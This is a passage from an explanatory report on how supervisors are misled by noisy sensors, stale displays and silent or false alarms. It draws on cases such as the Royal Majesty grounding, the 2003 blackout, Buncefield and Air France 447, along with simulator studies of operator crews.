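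The 2005 experiment tested larger amounts of noise. Twenty students completed 60 trials with normal industrial noise, then 50 more in which the noise rose in steps to ten times that level. Completion times increased, more so for the students with the graphics. The other students' control became less stable at first, but returned to its earlier stability when the noise was highest. St-Cyr and Vicente suspected that these students had found a new strategy, but had not collected the data to check. Practice may also have helped, since everyone faced the highest noise last.

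Both experiments added noise to every sensor at once, which seldom happens in a real plant. St-Cyr's 2006 experiment, again with 20 students, added noise only to selected sensors. This time the noise did not affect the students without the graphics, but those who had the graphics became slower and less stable. They had relied on the shapes when noise was low, and changed their strategy once noise distorted the shapes.

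When sensors are noisy, people may still do better with graphics than without them, even if the noise reduces their performance more. Someone whose time rises from four minutes to six, for example, is still faster than someone who takes eight minutes throughout. St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, found a difference of this kind when they gradually increased the noise on selected sensors in a later version of the simulation. Participants with the graphic reached their targets faster at every level of noise, and their control was more stable. The NRC also recommends keeping such graphics and reducing the harm from faulty sensors, because the graphics help operators most with unplanned events.

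### How far the results apply to real plants

The experiments by Reising and Sanderson and by St-Cyr and Vicente used students who were still learning to control a simple system. Professional operators may do better, because they know more about which combinations of readings are physically possible. In Vicente's results, professionals outperformed both groups of students. But professionals have also learned to trust their instruments, so the student experiments can't establish how often a professional crew would misdiagnose a failed sensor.

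The groups were also small. With only 11 students in a group, a few unusually good or bad ones could noticeably change its score. Jones and colleagues cite an experiment in which people still performed very differently after six months of training with an ecological display. Jones and colleagues wanted any plant considering such graphics to first test them extensively in a full simulator, paying particular attention to how the displays fail.

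## Screens that show old data as current, 1995 to 2013

The students in these experiments received faulty readings, but the readings kept arriving. On a networked display, new data can stop arriving while the screen still looks normal.

Suppose the caretaker replaces the basement panel with a tablet. The float on the roof sends the water level to a server every minute, the server stores the latest value, and the tablet fetches it every second. At 9:01 the float's transmitter fails, so the server keeps the 9:00 value of 4,000 litres. At 11:00 the tablet fetches that value, redraws the tank and prints "updated 11:00" underneath. The tablet did redraw the screen at 11:00, but the water level it shows is two hours old.

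To calculate the data's age, the tablet needs the time the float measured the water. If it uses the time the value reached the server, the age will leave out any delay on the way there. If it uses the time it draws the picture, the age will always be close to zero.

A gap in the data is even harder to notice when software fills it with an estimate, so that the number keeps changing, or combines new readings from some sensors with old ones from others. Messages can also wait in a queue, as they did at Three Mile Island, where the alarm printer fell far behind the alarms.

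### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island. Its officers thought they were in a shipping lane about 17 nautical miles away. Nobody was hurt. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to a loose antenna cable.

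The ship's GPS receiver cable came loose about an hour after departure. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, calculating the ship's position from its last known position, speed and compass heading. This method doesn't account for wind and current pushing a ship sideways. Over the voyage, the ship drifted off its route at an average of about half a knot, too slowly for anyone aboard to feel.

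The main console showed the ship moving along its planned route on a map, and nothing on that screen changed when the satellite data stopped. The NTSB says the crew missed the problem for more than 34 hours, roughly the whole voyage. According to the ship's automatic log, the final loss of satellite data came at 1:11 p.m. on 9 June, about 33 hours before the grounding. The console kept updating the ship's position, but by the end that position was based on a satellite measurement about 33 hours old.

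The receiver, made by Raytheon, did attach a status code to its data. To report a failure, it changed the code from "valid" to "invalid" and went on sending positions. The designers at STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a failed receiver to send blank or unchanging positions, so they did not program the autopilot to read the code.

The receiver also chirped for one second and showed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters. It was in the chart room behind the console, where the officer on watch would probably not have heard the chirp. The officers read the receiver's coordinates every hour to plot the ship's position on a paper chart, but all of them testified that they never saw the abbreviations, although they knew what the abbreviations meant. The hourly plots were not an independent check on the map, because both used the same GPS positions and were bound to agree.

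A shared source also made the autopilot's alarm for bad positions ineffective. The autopilot did its own dead reckoning and sounded the alarm if its result differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. The receiver normally used satellites, but after the cable came loose it used dead reckoning too, based on the same compass and speed readings as the autopilot. The two positions therefore stayed almost identical however far the ship drifted.

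The officers had some reason to assume that the GPS was working if the alarm didn't sound. On earlier voyages, when the GPS signal was poor, the map had jumped about and this alarm had usually sounded, so they had learned to expect a GPS failure to be obvious. The NTSB calls this "primary/backup inversion", a term from Wiener and Curry for relying on a backup warning instead of checking the main indicator.

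Several other instruments could have exposed the error. The ship's Loran-C, a navigation system that used radio stations on land, showed the correct position at the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. By then the real error was probably more than ten miles, and the NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two. An alarm for shallow water might have given up to 40 minutes' warning, but someone had left it at 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of the usual 3. Since the satellite data stopped, the automatic log at the back of the bridge had recorded a speed of exactly 12.7 knots and a course that flipped between 197 and 0 degrees, while the ship was steering about 336.

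The false position also affected how the officers interpreted their surroundings. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about when and where he expected the one at the entrance to the shipping lane. He did not confirm it by eye, and it was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the entrance. The second officer, who took over from him, never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that the radar might have missed the buoy. When lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead, he took no action.

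His explanation is fairly direct evidence that the display changed a supervisor's judgement, although he had an obvious motive to blame the equipment. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, their training, the design of the system and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs.

### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 a power failure that began in Ohio spread across the northeastern United States and part of Canada. It left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The official inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, found that operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had no alarms for much of the afternoon and did not know it.

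The alarm software stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m. while processing an alarm. New data piled up behind it, and no more alarms reached the control room. The rest of the computer system generally kept collecting accurate readings. Operators could have found the growing problems by searching the individual screens, but they saw no need to because they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing important had changed.

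At 2:41 the server running the alarm software failed. The software, still stalled, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, but their pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading. The moving paper showed only that the printers were running. The Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed the flat lines.

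FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic messages about the failed servers but did not tell the operators. At 3:08 the staff restarted the main server, confirmed that all its programs were running and believed they had solved the problem. The alarm program was running but still frozen. A phone call to the control room to ask whether alarms had returned would have revealed this.

At 2:32 AEP, a neighbouring utility, phoned the control room to report that a high-voltage line had briefly cut out. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm or log entry for it. They relied on an outdated picture of the grid and discounted this and later warnings from outside. More than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect the alarm software, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the electricity industry's reliability council. By then they had lost three high-voltage lines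 to contact with trees without knowing it.

FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system itself, although later grid rules require such an alarm. One way to provide it is to send a test alarm every few minutes and alert the operators by a separate route if the test alarm does not appear. An absence of alarms would then be evidence that the grid was normal, because operators would be alerted if the alarm system failed.

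MISO, the regional grid operator, might have noticed what FirstEnergy had missed. It used a state estimator, a program that combines grid measurements with a model of which lines are connected. If the model includes a line that is out of service, the measured flows will not fit the model, and the program may fail to find a solution. According to the Task Force, inaccurate data made MISO's state estimator ineffective from 12:15 p.m. Another Ohio line went out of service at 2:02 and made the problem worse. MISO could not fully see how precarious FirstEnergy's grid was until 4:04, minutes before the failure spread.

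Better displays might not have prevented the blackout. FirstEnergy had lost a power station at 1:31 p.m., before the alarms failed, and had not analysed whether its grid could survive the loss of another line or plant. It did not do such studies routinely. Working alarms would have shown the operators which lines they had lost, but not necessarily how close the grid was to collapse.

### The overfilled tower at Texas City

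A reading can be seconds old and still depend on information that is decades out of date. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes how operators restarting part of the refinery pumped liquid into a tall distillation tower for over three hours. An operator had closed the valve that should have let the liquid out, but the control room display showed the level in the tower falling.

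The tower was 170 feet tall, but its level instrument measured only a 5-foot span within the bottom 9 feet. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, the normal level was 6½ feet and the liquid reached 158 feet shortly before the accident. The CSB found that the instrument's settings came from data sheets that probably nobody had updated since 1975.

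The instrument measured how hard the liquid pushed up on a weight hanging in it, and converted that push into a height by assuming a fixed density. Once the liquid covered the weight, adding more did not raise the reading. But the operators were also heating the liquid, which made it less dense, so it pushed less and the reading fell while the tower filled. A time stamp would not have exposed this fault, because each measurement was current and only the assumptions used to interpret it were out of date.

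A separate switch should have set off an alarm at 7.9 feet, but it didn't work. The tower's only other level indicator was a glass for viewing the liquid directly, which workers had already reported as faulty. They had also reported problems with the level instrument.

The operators' best remaining check was to compare the flows in and out, but the CSB found that the control room display did not make the imbalance clear enough. This part of the refinery could process up to 45,000 barrels a day, or about 79,000 gallons an hour. Even at half that rate, three hours of pumping would put about 118,000 gallons into the tower. The tower was 12.5 feet wide, so its bottom 9 feet could hold only about 8,000 gallons. An operator who added up the flows could therefore have seen, without knowing anything about the instrument's settings, that the level reading was impossible.

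Other conditions also made this harder for the operators. They were probably tired after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and BP had not provided the extra control room operator that its own staffing assessment recommended for startups. The level in the tower had also been high during most earlier startups, so even a correct reading might have concerned them less than it should have.

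### Weather radar in the cockpit

Many pilots of small planes can view images from NEXRAD, the U.S. network of weather radars on the ground. A provider combines scans from many radars into one image, called a mosaic, and sends it to the plane. The cockpit display shows the mosaic's age in minutes, but that age is counted from when the provider made the mosaic, not from when the radars observed the weather, as ATC Network's *NTSB issues safety alert to pilots on limitations of in-cockpit weather radar* explains. Plane & Pilot's *When Using NEXRAD Can Be Dangerous* adds that a new mosaic may contain old scans if some radars have not supplied fresh data.

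The NTSB (2012) warned in a safety alert that the oldest data in a mosaic could be 15 to 20 minutes older than the age shown on the display. It called gaps this large extreme and did not believe they were typical.

Even so, a gap of this size can put a storm in a very different place. A storm moving at 30 knots covers 30 nautical miles in an hour. If the display shows it where it was 15 minutes ago, the storm is now this far from its displayed position:

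30 × 15/60 = 7.5 nautical miles

Suppose the display gives the data's age as one minute. A careful pilot will assume that the storm has moved half a mile in that minute, and will still be wrong by 7 miles. If the storm is heading straight for the plane's route, a planned gap of 10 miles is really only 3.

This calculation assumes that the storm moves without changing. A storm that grows quickly may be much smaller on an old picture, or missing altogether. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) describes a plane that broke up in a developing rain shower, killing the pilot and four passengers. According to the NTSB, the last three pictures the pilot received should each have been labeled one minute old, but the weather in them was six, seven and almost eight minutes old. Investigators could not ask the pilot how much the pictures had influenced the decision to keep flying.

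Showing the time of the oldest scan in the picture looks like a simple remedy. Pilots can also check other sources, such as a weather briefing before the flight.

Air Facts Journal called the NTSB's suggestion that pilots had been unaware of the problem an insult to the people who train them. Those trainers had already explained that the displayed age was the age of the picture, not of the weather. Aviation Week later wrote that probably every current pilot knew about the delay, but it found 13 accidents in the NTSB's database in which the analysis mentioned NEXRAD. In eight of them, the pilot lost control in flight.

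If pilots know about the delay, these accidents suggest that knowing about it does not always keep them out of storms. But the list leaves out flights on which the pictures helped, and some of the 13 pilots might have flown into bad weather even without a radar picture.

### Whether knowing the age helps

A pilot can know that radar pictures are usually late without knowing how late a particular one is. Researchers have compared kinds of time label, such as an age in minutes or a clock time, by asking people to read the labels and compare two pictures. This tests whether people can work out the delay, but not whether they then stay further from the storm, so there is little evidence that a better label would change a pilot's decisions.

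An experiment on friendly-force tracking comes closer to answering the question. Tracking systems of this kind show soldiers where others on their own side are, so that they do not shoot them by mistake. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) had volunteers, mostly students and employees of a Canadian defence laboratory, play a soldier guarding a fixed position in a computer simulation. Figures crossed the scene one at a time, and the volunteers had to shoot the enemies and spare the friends. Friends and enemies followed the same paths on different trials, so volunteers could not tell which side a figure was on from its path. They could press a key to see a map with a blue dot for each friendly soldier.

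In their first experiment, with 24 people, the volunteers shot more enemies and fewer friends when they had a live map than when they had no aid. The next experiment also had 24 people, one of whom Bryant and Smith left out of the analysis for poor performance overall. Everyone completed four rounds in the same order:

1. a live map
2. a map that was 10 seconds late, with no warning
3. a map that was 10 seconds late, with a warning about the delay
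4. a live map again

The volunteers shot more than 90 per cent of the enemies in every round. They shot significantly more friends in both rounds with the late map than in either round with the live one. Tiredness can't easily explain this, because the number of friends shot fell again in the last round.

Bryant and Smith detected no effect of the warning when they compared the two late rounds (p = 0.82). If the warning had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they observed about 82 times in 100.

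A likely reason is that the volunteers learned from the warning that the dots were out of date, but not where their friends were now. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 15 metres in 10 seconds, so on a late map a figure with no dot beside it may be a friend who has walked away from the dot, whereas on a live map it must be an enemy. The volunteers could have waited and looked at the map again to see which way the dot was moving, but that meant leaving a possible enemy alone for longer. Instead, they became more willing to shoot at any figure, even after the warning.

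The result does not show that warnings are useless. Everyone did the unwarned round first, so some volunteers may have already noticed the delay or formed habits that the warning did not change. They also received one general warning about a fixed delay, rather than seeing the data's age beside each dot. With only 23 people in the analysis, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

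The second experiment also did not include a round without a map, so it cannot show whether a late map was worse than none. Bryant and Smith describe their simulation as simplified, with low-resolution graphics, and call for tests in more realistic conditions.

The trackers that American units carried in Iraq and Afghanistan did not share positions in real time either. AFCEA, a military communications association, reported soon after the main fighting in Iraq in 2003 that no known friendly-fire incident had involved a unit with the trackers. The report had no comparison group. Commanders also used the shared map largely to follow events and adjust their plans. A slightly old position is often good enough for planning a unit's next move, even when it is too old for deciding whether to shoot at a particular person.

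## Alarms that stay silent or sound at the wrong time, 1994 to 2012

Supervisors can't watch every reading all the time, so they leave some of the watching to alarms. They may act when an alarm sounds, a response researchers often call compliance. They may also relax and turn to other work while it is silent, which researchers often call reliance. Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly.

Bad alarm logic can affect how people respond both to an alarm and to its silence. If the caretaker's low-water alarm often rings while the tank is full, the caretaker will probably stop climbing to the roof when it rings. If it sometimes fails to ring when the tank is empty, the caretaker has to keep checking the gauge as well. A caretaker who doesn't know about the failures is worse off, like the FirstEnergy operators in 2003, who didn't know their alarm program had stalled and took its silence to mean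 that nothing was wrong.

### Three alarms on one gauge at Buncefield

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow from a pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. Two British regulators, acting together as the Competent Authority for major industrial hazards, investigated what happened next. According to their report, *Buncefield*, the tank's level gauge stuck at 3:05 the next morning. The control room screen kept showing the 3:05 level while the tank filled.

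The same gauge fed three alarms, set at increasing levels. The stuck reading was below all three levels, so none of the alarms could sound. The control room staff normally waited for these alarms when filling tanks, and nothing prompted them to look at Tank 912. At 5:37 petrol started to spill from vents in the roof. The vapour formed a cloud about 360 metres across, which exploded just after six o'clock. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

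Until shortly before the explosion, the pipeline was delivering 550 cubic metres an hour. If all of that went into Tank 912, the petrol that entered in the 152 minutes between the gauge sticking and the tank overflowing was at least:

550 × 152/60 = 1,393 cubic metres, or about 1.4 million litres

The tank held 6 million litres, so the level should have risen by almost a quarter of the tank's height while the screen showed no change. Operators at Texas City could have detected a false level reading by adding up the flows in and out, but the Buncefield staff couldn't easily do this because another site controlled the pipeline and they had no display of its flow. Nobody told them when the flow rose to 900 cubic metres an hour.

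They could still have noticed that the level had stopped rising. But the gauging system's single screen could fully show only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of the stack. The Competent Authority also found evidence that the staff were confused that night about which pipeline was filling which tank. Someone who brought the window forward might have taken the steady level to mean the tank wasn't filling.

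The depot also had a switch near the top of the tank, independent of the gauge, that should have sounded an alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. After each test of the switch, a padlock had to hold its test lever in the working position. The contractor that installed the switch left the padlock off, apparently thinking it was there to stop tampering. Without the padlock, the lever either stayed in the wrong position after a test or could fall into it, so the switch did not work on the night.

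There had been earlier signs that both devices were unreliable. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Staff sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and they did not always log the fault. In April 2004 the depot had learned that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but it kept using the tank for almost three months before replacing the switch. The Competent Authority points out that faults in each device made the depot more dependent on the other, and that managers did not examine the two together.

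The staff were not simply complacent. One asked for a back-up switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable. Others had brought a small alarm clock into the control room, mostly to keep track of deliveries from another pipeline. They sometimes also set it as an extra reminder that a tank was nearly full, and it would ring even if the gauge stuck.

The depot's eight control room supervisors also each used the three alarm levels differently. They sometimes let a tank fill past the second alarm, and occasionally past the third, because storage space was short. The written procedures did not specify when this was acceptable. Supervisors would therefore not always have stopped the flow at once in response to a working alarm, although it would have warned them that the tank was nearly full.

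Later versions of the gauging system could sound an alarm when the measured level did not match the filling data. Such an alarm could have drawn attention to the stuck gauge long before the tank was full, because it would have sounded when the reading did not change.

### The stall warning on Air France 447

The alarms at Buncefield were silent because their gauge had failed. An alarm can also be silent because its rules reject a correct reading.

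On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed almost two years later, and France's air accident investigators, the BEA, used them to reconstruct the flight. The BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) describes how the plane stalled at high altitude and remained stalled until it hit the water.

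A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The air then stops flowing smoothly over the wing, and the wing loses lift. Pilots reduce the angle by lowering the nose. The A330's computers normally prevent a stall even if a pilot pulls the control stick all the way back. If the computers lose reliable speed measurements, this protection turns off, and the pilots have to respond to a stall warning instead. The warning is a synthetic voice calling "stall, stall", a sound like a cricket and a general warning light.

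At about 2:10 a.m. universal time, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure the plane's speed. The displayed speeds dropped sharply and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, and the copilot who took the controls pulled the nose up too hard. The plane climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 and lost speed. The probes cleared and the false speeds lasted about a minute at most, but by then the plane was stalling.

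The warning sounds when the highest valid angle of attack exceeds a limit, which depends on the plane's speed. Sensors on the outside of the plane measure the angle, but they need enough air flowing past them to do so accurately. The designers therefore had the computers reject the angle readings whenever all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, partly to prevent false warnings. The rule has this effect:

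| Measured speeds | Angle of attack | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is 60 knots or more | Below the limit | Silent |
| At least one is 60 knots or more | Above the limit | Sounds |
| All three are below 60 knots | Any | Silent |

The warning is therefore silent both when the plane is flying normally and when the computers have stopped evaluating the angle of attack. The pilots couldn't tell which was the case by checking the angle, because the cockpit didn't display it.

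The 60-knot rule makes sense for a plane that really is moving slowly, such as one taxiing to the runway, but the stalled plane was moving fast. At the last recorded moment it was falling at 10,912 feet a minute, or about 108 knots, not counting any forward speed. Because its nose was up as it fell, the air struck it largely from below, and the probes measured far less than its true speed.

The warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds as the plane entered the stall. The captain returned to the cockpit near the end of this time, and within seconds all the measured speeds had become invalid and the warning stopped. At about 2:12 the warning was silent even though the plane was in a severe stall, with an angle of attack of around 40 degrees.

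After that the warning stopped and started several times. When the copilot correctly pushed the nose down, the angle of attack fell and the readings became valid again, so the warning came back because the angle was still far above the limit. When he wrongly pulled the nose up, the measured speed fell, the computers rejected the angle readings and the warning stopped.

According to the BEA, the copilot responded to the returning warning by pulling the nose up at least twice. The alarm may have taught him to do the wrong thing, but he had also pulled the nose up earlier, while the warning was sounding continuously, so he may have pulled up for the same reasons as before. The recorders stored his stick movements, which don't show how he interpreted the warning.

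The reversed warning also came too late to have caused the stall. The BEA thought it was "doubtless already too late" to recover by then, and did not list the 60-knot rule separately among the causes of the accident. It concluded that the repeated starts and stops may have made the situation considerably harder for the captain to analyse. He had been out of the cockpit during the climb and had seconds to work out what was wrong, with an alarm that no longer matched the state of the plane.

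The same rule may have done more harm at the start. The stall warning sounded very briefly a few seconds after the autopilot disconnected. BEA calculates that the copilot's movements should have kept it going for several seconds, but the drop in measured speeds cut it short. The other copilot asked, "What is that?", possibly about the warning. Neither of them clearly mentioned it again.

### Why many crews ignored the warning

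The 54-second warning worked correctly and started on time. The plane probably began to shake a few seconds later, as planes do when they approach a stall. The crew had time to lower the nose but didn't. Finding out why requires a comparison with other crews, and BEA had a rough one.

Investigators collected reports from 17 other flights that had lost their speed readings in similar conditions. Almost all the crews who heard the stall warning on these flights found it surprising and thought it irrelevant. BEA therefore concluded that other crews might well have failed to react to the first brief warning, as the Air France crew did.

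Those earlier crews had reason to respond as they did. At cruising altitude, the angle of attack is normally only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the stall warning. Moderate turbulence can push it past that limit for an instant, and the warning voice may stop before finishing the word "stall". The warning is correct, but the plane soon returns to a safe angle by itself as long as the pilots keep its speed, attitude and thrust steady. BEA considered that these cases needed no immediate action and that such warnings were likely to make the alarm less credible.

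A pilot could reasonably learn to ignore brief stall warnings and act on long ones. But the 60-knot rule can cut a serious warning short, making it sound like one caused by turbulence. This may have happened with the first warning on Air France 447. It can't excuse the response to the second warning, which lasted much longer than turbulence would explain.

Training gave pilots little help in distinguishing stall warnings that required action from those that did not. The copilots had practised stalls during their basic training and in one or two simulator sessions for a smaller Airbus. They did the simulator exercises at about 10,000 feet, where the plane's normal angle is further from the limit than in cruise. They knew each warning was coming, had prepared their response and had to act on it. Pilots rarely heard the warning in cruise, and when they did, it was nearly always unexpected and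 required no action.

The 17 flights show that the Air France crew's first reaction was common, but they are weaker evidence of why crews disbelieved the warning. All 17 crews had lost their speed readings, and no comparison group heard the same warning with all its instruments working. The disbelief may have come from previous brief warnings, the confusing displays or a belief that an Airbus could not stall.

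### When it is reasonable to ignore an alarm

A detector can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, if the thing it detects is rare. Suppose an alarm checks a machine at regular intervals, and the machine has a fault in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The alarm detects 99 per cent of the faults and falsely sounds in 1 per cent of the checks when there is no fault. In 100,000 checks, the results would be:

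| | Alarm sounds | Alarm is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | 99 | 1 |
| No fault | 999 | 98,901 |

The alarm sounds 1,098 times, and 99 of those alarms are real:

99 / (99 + 999) = 0.09

So only about 9 per cent of the alarms are real. Silence is much more reliable, since only 1 of the 98,902 silent checks misses a fault. A supervisor could sensibly relax while this alarm is silent, even if they doubt it when it sounds.

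There are about ten false alarms for every real one, so the supervisor should respond to all of them only if ignoring a real fault is more than about ten times worse than responding needlessly. Suppose the caretaker takes 20 minutes to climb to the roof and back. Responding to every alarm then uses about 200 minutes on false alarms for each real fault. That is worthwhile if an ignored fault could flood the flats below, but not if it would only mean an hour's extra cleaning.

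The false alarms in this calculation should include any alarm that requires no action, even if the sensor was right, such as the brief stall warnings in turbulence. Nobody has supplied the figures needed to calculate what share of stall warnings in cruise require action. Even a share well below 9 per cent could justify a response, because an airliner loses some altitude when the pilot gently lowers the nose, while ignoring a real stall can destroy the plane.

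That comparison assumes the pilot believes a needless response is harmless. Lowering the nose also makes a plane speed up, so a pilot who thinks the plane is already flying too fast may think it dangerous to obey a stall warning. Some of the Air France copilot's actions suggest that he thought his plane was flying too fast. Fifty-one seconds after the second warning began, he said, "I have the impression we have speed", and cut the engines to idle.

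Designers can make an alarm more believable by reducing false alarms. In the example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent leaves about 100 false alarms and 99 real ones, so about half of all alarms are real. Improving detection from 99 to 100 per cent instead would raise the share of real alarms only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent.

But a change that removes false alarms often removes some real ones as well. If the change that cut false alarms to 0.1 per cent also reduced detection to 90 per cent, then 47 per cent of alarms would be real, but the alarm would miss 10 faults instead of 1. The supervisor would have more reason to act on an alarm, but could rely less on its silence. The 60-knot rule similarly prevented false warnings at low speeds but also silenced the warning in a deep stall.

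The averages also don't show when the misses happen. A supervisor can allow for an alarm that misses 1 fault in 100 at random, but an alarm with the same average might work perfectly until the worst moment and then stop sounding. The supervisor couldn't learn this from ordinary experience. The gauge at Buncefield stuck often enough for the staff to notice, but few pilots will ever have been in a deep stall, so few could have found out from experience that the warning stops there.

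### Other signals in the cockpit

Some of the other information available to the pilots contradicted the stall warning. The main display includes green crossbars, called the flight director, which show the pilot how to move the nose to follow a chosen path. When the speed readings became unreliable, the crossbars disappeared, but the flight director stayed on. The crossbars came back whenever the computers accepted the data again. Four seconds before the second stall warning, they reappeared with a target climb of 1,400 feet a minute and indicated that the copilot should raise the nose slightly.

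BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow the flight director bars. Because the bars disappear when the data is bad, their return suggests that the data is good again and makes them seem more trustworthy. The procedure for unreliable speeds tells pilots to switch the flight director off, but neither copilot called for the procedure. Crews on the other flights rarely used it either.

A second screen lists failures and the actions to take. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but this screen did not show the disagreement. It listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and the messages changed quickly as new ones took priority. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, so a pilot could easily conclude that the danger was flying too fast. The shaking may have strengthened this idea, because pilots learned to associate shaking with excessive speed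 as well as with a stall, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall.

No visual signal specific to the stall confirmed the spoken warning. A red and black strip on the speed display normally marks the speed at which the plane will stall, but it disappears when the computers reject the speed data. The general warning light comes on for many emergencies, so it did not specifically indicate a stall.

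In the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the second stall warning, another alarm, a chord that signals a departure from the chosen altitude, sounded for 34 seconds. The stall warning sounded for 2. One of the crew pressed an illuminated amber button, which cancelled a different alert. The button that would have silenced the chord was next to it but was not lit. BEA could not tell whether the crew member pressed the amber button by reflex or in a failed attempt to stop the noise.

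The altitude alarm was also accurate, since the plane had left its altitude, but it sounded regardless of what else the crew needed to hear. By the time the more urgent warning began, the pilots had been hearing an alarm for most of a minute, and nothing they did had stopped it.

BEA cites research in which people tended to favour what they saw over what they heard when the two conflicted. It also cites a later study of brain activity during a piloting task, which seemed to support this for pilots under a heavy workload. This is a plausible reason why the copilots might follow the crossbars rather than the voice, but it doesn't establish that they failed to hear the voice. The copilot set the engines to full thrust soon after the warning began. Pilots learn to do this as part of the response to an approaching stall at low altitude, so he may have recognised the warning but responded incorrectly.

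BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring a direct display of the angle of attack. The crew could have checked the voice warning against such a display, but not if it also went blank below 60 knots. BEA also suggested that a stall warning that is always active might be useful in some conditions, and Flying magazine reports that it recommended a review of how the warning works at very low speeds. A warning without the 60-knot rule would have kept sounding as the plane fell, whichever way the copilot moved the nose. It might also sound falsely when a plane really is moving slowly, so designers would need another way to detect this, such as checking whether the wheels are on the ground.

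## How crews handle false readings and the procedures that rely on them, 2000 to 2019

*There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye* (Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns, 2000) describes how nuclear operators observed on ordinary shifts checked instruments against each other, looked for redundant evidence and adapted their displays so that important changes stood out. These operators trusted their displays less than accident reports can make supervisors seem to. The Buncefield staff did much the same when they set an alarm clock to back up a gauge they distrusted.

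These habits are the best reason to doubt that a false reading will fool a skilled crew. But an operator can spend half an hour checking a suspicious gauge when the plant is running normally. In an emergency, there is less time and many readings change at once, so a wrong one stands out less. Experimenters have to insert a false reading in a simulator to find out how often crews catch one in those conditions.

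The largest experiments of this kind were designed to test methods of human reliability analysis (HRA), which estimate how likely a crew is to make a particular error. These methods often give different answers. The International HRA Empirical Study compared specialists' predictions with the performance of 14 licensed crews in simulated emergencies at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. To tell good predictions from bad ones, the organisers needed some crews to fail. They therefore made several scenarios very hard, partly by giving the crews false readings.

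### A leaking valve shown as closed

Bye, Lois and colleagues (2011), in *International HRA Empirical Study*, describe a scenario in which a tube broke inside a steam generator and water from the reactor leaked into the steam side. To slow the leak, the crew had to lower the reactor's pressure. A pump failure had weakened the spray they would normally use, so they opened a relief valve of the kind that stuck open at Three Mile Island. When they tried to close it, this valve also stuck slightly open, letting through about 6 per cent of its full flow.

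For seven crews, the simulated position sensor failed and the panel showed the valve as closed. For the other seven, the panel showed it as open. To pass, a crew had to give the order to close the block valve on the same line within five minutes.

| | Panel showed "closed" | Panel showed "open" |
|---|---|---|
| Crews | 7 | 7 |
| Missed the five-minute limit | 7 | 0 |
| Fastest order | 5 min 53 s | 13 s |
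| Slowest order | 33 min 8 s, and three crews never gave it | 2 min 58 s |

Chance is a poor explanation for this difference, even with so few crews. Suppose the indication had no effect, and seven of the 14 crews were going to miss the limit whichever panel they saw. There are 3,432 ways to choose seven crews out of 14, so the probability that random assignment would put all seven late crews in the "closed" group is 1 in 3,432. Investigators at Three Mile Island had only one crew, so they could not make this kind of comparison.

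However, the crews had very little evidence besides the indicator. During those five minutes the emergency pumps were replacing the water that escaped, so six of the seven crews saw steady or slightly rising reactor pressure when they checked it. The alarm on the tank that catches the valve's discharge had already cleared, and it always sounds when a crew uses the valve anyway. To learn more, someone would have had to look up the tank's pressure and level without a prompt from the procedure, and Bye and colleagues conclude that the crews had no obvious reason to do so. The result therefore shows how much crews depend on an indicator when it is almost their only evidence, but not that they ignore evidence against it.

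Like the crews who were given a false reading, the successful crews trusted the indicator, which in their case was correct. Five of them ordered the block valve closed within 30 seconds and without discussion, although the leak was too small for the pressure to confirm that the relief valve was open. They would probably have done the same if the panel had falsely shown a shut valve as open.

The false indication also led the crews to make the leak worse. Believing the valve was closed, they continued the procedure and stopped the emergency pumps. The pressure then began to fall, which gave them their first clear sign of a leak. The crew that nearly met the limit had noticed falling pressure earlier because an operator had been adjusting the pressure with the spray, which was not part of the procedure. That operator ordered the block valve closed without telling the rest of the crew.

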